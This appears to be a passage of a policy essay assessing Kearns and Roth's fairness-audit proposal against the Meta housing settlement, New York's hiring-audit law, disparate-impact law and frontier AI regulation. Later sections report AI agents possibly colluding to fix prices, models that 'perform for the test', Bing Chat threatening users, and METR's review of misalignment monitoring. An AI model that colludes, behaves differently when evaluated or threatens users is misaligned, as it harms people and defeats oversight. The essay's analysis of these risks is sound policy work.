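Kearns and Roth's essay also used Facebook's housing advertisements as an example, and in this case the government came closest to their design. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw these advertisements. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and stopped using one of its audience-finding tools for housing. It also had to build a system to correct how it delivered housing advertisements.

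The system compares the users eligible to see an advertisement, given the advertiser's choices, with those who actually see it. The Justice Department called the difference a variance and required Meta to reduce it for both sex and estimated race or ethnicity. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience and 62 per cent of the actual one, the variance is 12 per cent. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance by sex down to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of the relevant advertisements, and the variance by race down to the same level for 81 per cent.

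Meta therefore had a definition, a tolerance, a duty to design its system to meet them, and regular checks. Kearns and Roth had proposed that the government send its own queries, but instead Meta reported its results to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta had proposed and the government had accepted, and Guidehouse verified them. The targets also allowed almost one advertisement in five to exceed the limit for race. Because the measure takes the eligible audience as given, an advertisement aimed at a mostly white area can pass while reaching very few Black users.

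Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last one that December. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, records no final outcome. The court's oversight was due to run until June 2026.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers many more companies but requires much less of them. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. The ratio also doesn't show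 whether the tool picks good employees.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one has to audit it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law or may not have used a covered tool, and outsiders cannot tell which.

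The published audits are hard to trust. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only when auditors separated applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and not by sex alone. The law requires the combined breakdown, as Kearns and colleagues' work would recommend, but it lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

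In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to one group, compared with 28 per cent if they resembled the rest. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator instead of real applicants' scores, and others pooled data from several employers. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm and what evidence to collect.

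The city did little to catch bad audits. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. Kearns and Roth feared that agencies would lack technical experts. This department could have consulted the city's technology office but did not. It missed problems in published documents, which are far easier to check than a live model.

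The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still pointing out the enforcement gaps to employers. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was predicting that the department's enforcement in general would become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

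### What a measured gap means in law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has unequal effects. Unequal effects alone do not prove unlawful disparate impact. In an employment case, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused them, and the company can reply that its business needs the practice. The company can still lose if a less harmful alternative would have worked as well. Kearns and Roth's plots of error against unfairness would be useful evidence because they can show whether a fairer model was available with little loss of accuracy.

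Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered them, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on the doctrine. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds.

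The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so job applicants and tenants can still sue. The law on lending is less certain, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws.

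The order's rationale is that disparate-impact liability pushes companies to take race into account. Kearns and Roth's remedy does require a lender to use race, at least when it trains or tests a model. A lender that finds a racial gap could therefore face a state or private claim if it leaves the model unchanged, or a claim of intentional discrimination if it uses race to adjust the model.

A New York employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.7 adds to its legal risk by giving rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. They conclude that employers have a strong incentive not to find out whether their hiring tools produce such a gap.

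## Whether the approach extends to generative models, agents and frontier AI

Kearns and Roth made their case before ChatGPT existed, with models in mind that do one job, such as predicting who will repay a loan. In 2020 they joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as Amazon Scholars, while remaining professors at Penn. Kearns has since written about generative models, which produce text, images or code on request, and about agents, which act on a user's behalf. Amazon published these essays and sells such services, so the essays are not a neutral guide to how strictly governments should regulate the technology. They are more useful for what Kearns concedes about the limits of his method.

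### Fairness in open-ended text

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, using probabilities learned from many documents. In his 2023 essay *Responsible AI in the generative era*, Kearns asked what it would mean for such a model to be fair. He imagined a prompt in which a Dr. Hanson studies a patient's chart. A fair model might continue with "he" and "she" about equally often.

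An auditor could check this with queries alone, using a thousand completions to estimate the share of male pronouns to within about three percentage points, without the repayment records that are so hard to get in lending. It is harder to decide what that share should be. Kearns pointed out that the same rule would presumably apply to nurses, pilots, carpenters and so on, until the list became unmanageable. The rule would also be wrong if the prompt gave Dr. Hanson a beard, or described a player in the Women's National Basketball Association. A model might also write about women in a very slightly more negative tone, which he thought would be very hard even to detect. He concluded that the more open-ended the output, the harder fairness is to define, measure and enforce.

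Later research supports Kearns's point about subtle bias. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite studies in which models trained not to make harmful statements about particular groups still associated those groups with different words and ideas. A regulator who counted only explicit harmful statements would pass these models.

Kearns proposes testing a model for a specific use. A bank that wants a language model to judge loan applications could compare false rejection rates across groups, as it would for any lending model. A marketing firm that uses one to simulate a focus group would need a different test, because it wants to know whether men and women prefer different products.

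This keeps Kearns and Roth's method for uses that somebody has identified as risky. But the audit covers the bank's whole system, including its instructions to the model, and the result may not hold if any part changes. Wang, Barocas and two colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that different instructions or extra training can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. A regulator would therefore need the repeated tests Kearns and Roth proposed even more than it does for ordinary lending models. It would also face the same legal limits on using race. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that computer scientists' technical solutions may be infeasible or illegal.

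Some requirements for generative models are easier to state. Kearns described a watermark that secretly divides the possible next words into a red list and a green list, each with about half the probability, and lets the model choose only green words. A person who doesn't know the lists would write ten green words in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and twenty about once in a million. A regulator could limit how often a test for the watermark mistakes human writing for the model's. However, the test depends on the developer's cooperation and cannot identify text from models without the watermark.

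Kearns also suggested that differential privacy might eventually limit how far models copy their training data. The definition applies to language models, but it protects one record at a time. If a person's story appears in k documents, the guarantee allows those documents together to change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^(kε), rather than e^ε. With ε at 0.1 and 100 documents, that factor is about 22,000.

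### Uses that the developer never sees

*Responsible AI in the wild*, published by Amazon Science, describes Kearns and Roth's experience at AWS. They had arrived with definitions of fairness that assume the tester knows each person's race, sex or age. Recordings for a speech-transcription service do not include that information, and Kearns and Roth thought it might be unwise to guess race from a voice. AWS instead compared how often the service got words wrong for speakers with different accents.

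That measure suits the task, but accent is only loosely related to ancestry and usually reveals nothing about age or sex. So AWS also collected recordings from speakers who reported their own demographic details. A regulator would have to recruit similar volunteers, which would cost much more than sending automated queries.

Customers also use the service in conditions AWS cannot foresee. Kearns and Roth imagined a hospital where doctors dictate notes near new imaging equipment that hums at an unusual frequency. The noise could increase errors more for some accents than for others. A regulator who tested the service at AWS would miss this problem. New and Castro's proposal to hold the operator responsible fits this case fairly well, since only the hospital can test the service there. But Wang and Barocas expect costly disputes over blame with generative models, because a customer can alter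 a model so much that nobody can separate the developer's contribution from the customer's.

Outsiders can find some of these problems. Kearns and Roth wrote that scientists, journalists and non-profit groups were testing AI services without the developers' knowledge, and that AWS had received bad publicity as a result. They favoured "bias bounties", modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for reporting security flaws. In early versions, contestants looked for groups of people on whom a model performed badly, much as the auditor program does in Kearns's work on subgroup fairness. But a company that runs a bounty chooses what to open to contestants. Kearns and Roth linked such openness to Amazon's voluntary commitments to the White House on outside testing, whereas in 2020 they had wanted regulation.

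### Agents

In 2025 Kearns wrote about AI agents in *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, published by Amazon Science. His main example is an assistant that knows a user's calendar and tastes, and books and pays for trips. He wrote that generative AI builds on decades of research, but agentic AI has "no such deep scientific substrate".

That weakens the case for regulating agents the way he and Roth proposed for lenders. In 2019 and 2020 they could point to working definitions and algorithms, and say that companies and governments only had to use them. For many questions about agents, a regulator would have to write the requirement before researchers knew how to state or test it.

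Kearns thinks the hardest part is getting people to say what they want. He leaves his office door open, closed or locked by rules he follows without thinking and would struggle to write down. An agent with access to someone's accounts and passwords needs rules at least as complicated. He wrote that formal languages for such rules already exist, but that people need help expressing their wishes in them. A regulator can set one fairness tolerance for every lender, but an agent's correct behaviour depends partly on its user, so an auditor has no common standard for counting mistakes.

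Narrower requirements look more practical. Kearns says an AI travel agent should not reveal its user's savings to an airline's agent. An auditor could give the agent a fictitious bank balance, have it book 100 flights and count how often the balance appears in its messages. This test works as long as agents communicate in words, but Kearns expects them to switch to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and that people cannot read. Researchers have only begun to study how much of the original information someone could reconstruct from embeddings.

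Agents may also cause harm together that separate audits would miss. Kearns mentions a study claiming that language models can collude to fix prices. To test for such collusion, a regulator would have to put several companies' agents into a simulated market. Researchers already run simpler experiments on how models interact. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. People usually offer between $3 and $5, and Kearns reports that language models in an early study behaved almost exactly as people do. Such experiments can show how agents tend to behave, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as collusion.

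### Rare and catastrophic harm

In December 2019 Kearns told the Carnegie Council that he and Roth were "not fearful of the singularity" and did not expect robots to become "our overlords". He said that people design algorithms and remain in control of them, even if they do not always understand them. He said this nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, so it is poor evidence of what either man thinks about today's systems. None of the three Amazon essays discusses catastrophic risk or proposes how governments should regulate frontier AI. Neither Kearns nor Roth made the comparisons below between the 2020 argument and frontier policy.

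Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers should address rare, society-wide disasters as well as fairness and privacy. Companies have little incentive to prevent these disasters because most of the harm would fall on others. Kearns and Roth make a similar case for regulating bias, but their method of measurement is harder to apply to rare disasters. A lending audit works because a model makes thousands of decisions and gets many of them wrong. An auditor who runs n independent tests and sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that an agent causes a serious accident less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests without an accident.

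Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. On their own, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must behave the same way in both. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) criticises oversight that relies on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, because models "perform for the test". An ordinary lending model gives an auditor the same answer it gives an applicant, unless the lender has rigged it, but an auditor cannot assume this of a general model.

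### Whether to wait for evidence

If frontier risks are this hard to measure, governments must decide whether to act before they can measure them. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues replied that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

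The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for evaluations, monitoring and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. Casper's group would start with rules that force companies to produce evidence.

Kearns and Roth's proposal has elements of both positions. Setting a fairness tolerance requires a good measure, but a regulator can begin audits to find out how large a problem is. For frontier AI, the regulator could require tests now and set limits once it understood the results. Kearns was less insistent on precision than the Brookings essay implies. In the 2019 interview he said that lawmakers rightly leave some details to the courts, and that computer scientists are wrong to want to "nail everything down". But he complained that Europe's data-protection law, which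 he had not read in full, protects privacy without defining it.

### What the new rules would measure

Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Existing figures show the need for one. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, cites Stanford University's count of incidents in a public database, which rose 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. People also used AI more, so the count alone cannot show whether AI became more dangerous. It has no denominator, unlike a false rejection rate, which is divided by the number of creditworthy applicants. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that this kind of measurement problem could undermine the new reporting laws in Europe and US states.

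The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of this duty depends on one uncertain definition. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

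The United States has no equivalent law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | What it examines | Who examines it | Threshold or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Roth's lending rule | False rejection rates by group | Regulator | For example, a gap of one percentage point |
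| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | European Commission | Fines and limits on market access |
| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | Evaluations that the new regulator sets up | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | New regulator | Approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers and their models | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

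The lending rule is the only one in the table with a number that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Any numbers in frontier rules mostly determine who has to comply. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ArcaMax reported that the draft bill preceding the FRONTIER Act covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

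Wang and Barocas describe computing power as easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, since a small model can be used to spread misinformation and a large one to model the climate. Companies can also design around a technical threshold. When the EU restricted crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to altering crops with chemicals and radiation, which may be no safer. Wang and Barocas would allow such thresholds for severe and plausible risks, including some catastrophic ones, if rules about particular uses would not work and the benefits outweighed the harm.

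Many governments have settled on a weaker requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks. A company that writes its own framework without further rules chooses both the measure and the limit, choices that Kearns and Roth wanted society to make. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a "democratic deficit". They propose that companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

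Others want the government to do more itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, with mandatory independent audits. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) similarly argues that audits achieve too little without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. New York City's hiring law also makes companies choose their own auditors, and some of the audits were poor.

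Frontier AI has far fewer developers than New York has employers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that the government's testing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. A well-funded agency could handle that few companies, so Kearns and Roth's plan for a regulator that does its own testing may be more practical for frontier AI than for lending.

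### Access beyond queries

Such an agency would need more than the black-box access that Kearns and Roth proposed. A lending model receives a limited set of facts and returns a decision, but a general model accepts almost any request, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. The auditor may also need to test the model without its safeguards, examine how the company trained it and read records of what the model did inside the company. An auditor who can only query a public product learns nothing about models that the company has not released.

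Two companies have begun to give outsiders this kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

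Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. METR's staff may see more of a company's internal work than securities regulators, whom Kearns and Roth cited as a precedent, learn from trading records. But financial regulators have a legal right to their data and can punish violations, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it and cannot order the company to change anything. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in a similar position, but with legal authority.

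Even good access does not guarantee a reliable measurement. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

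METR was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. A lending auditor with too little data can calculate how often the audit will miss a real gap, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the equivalent figure for misalignment. The limits of models' capabilities will also offer less reassurance as models improve.
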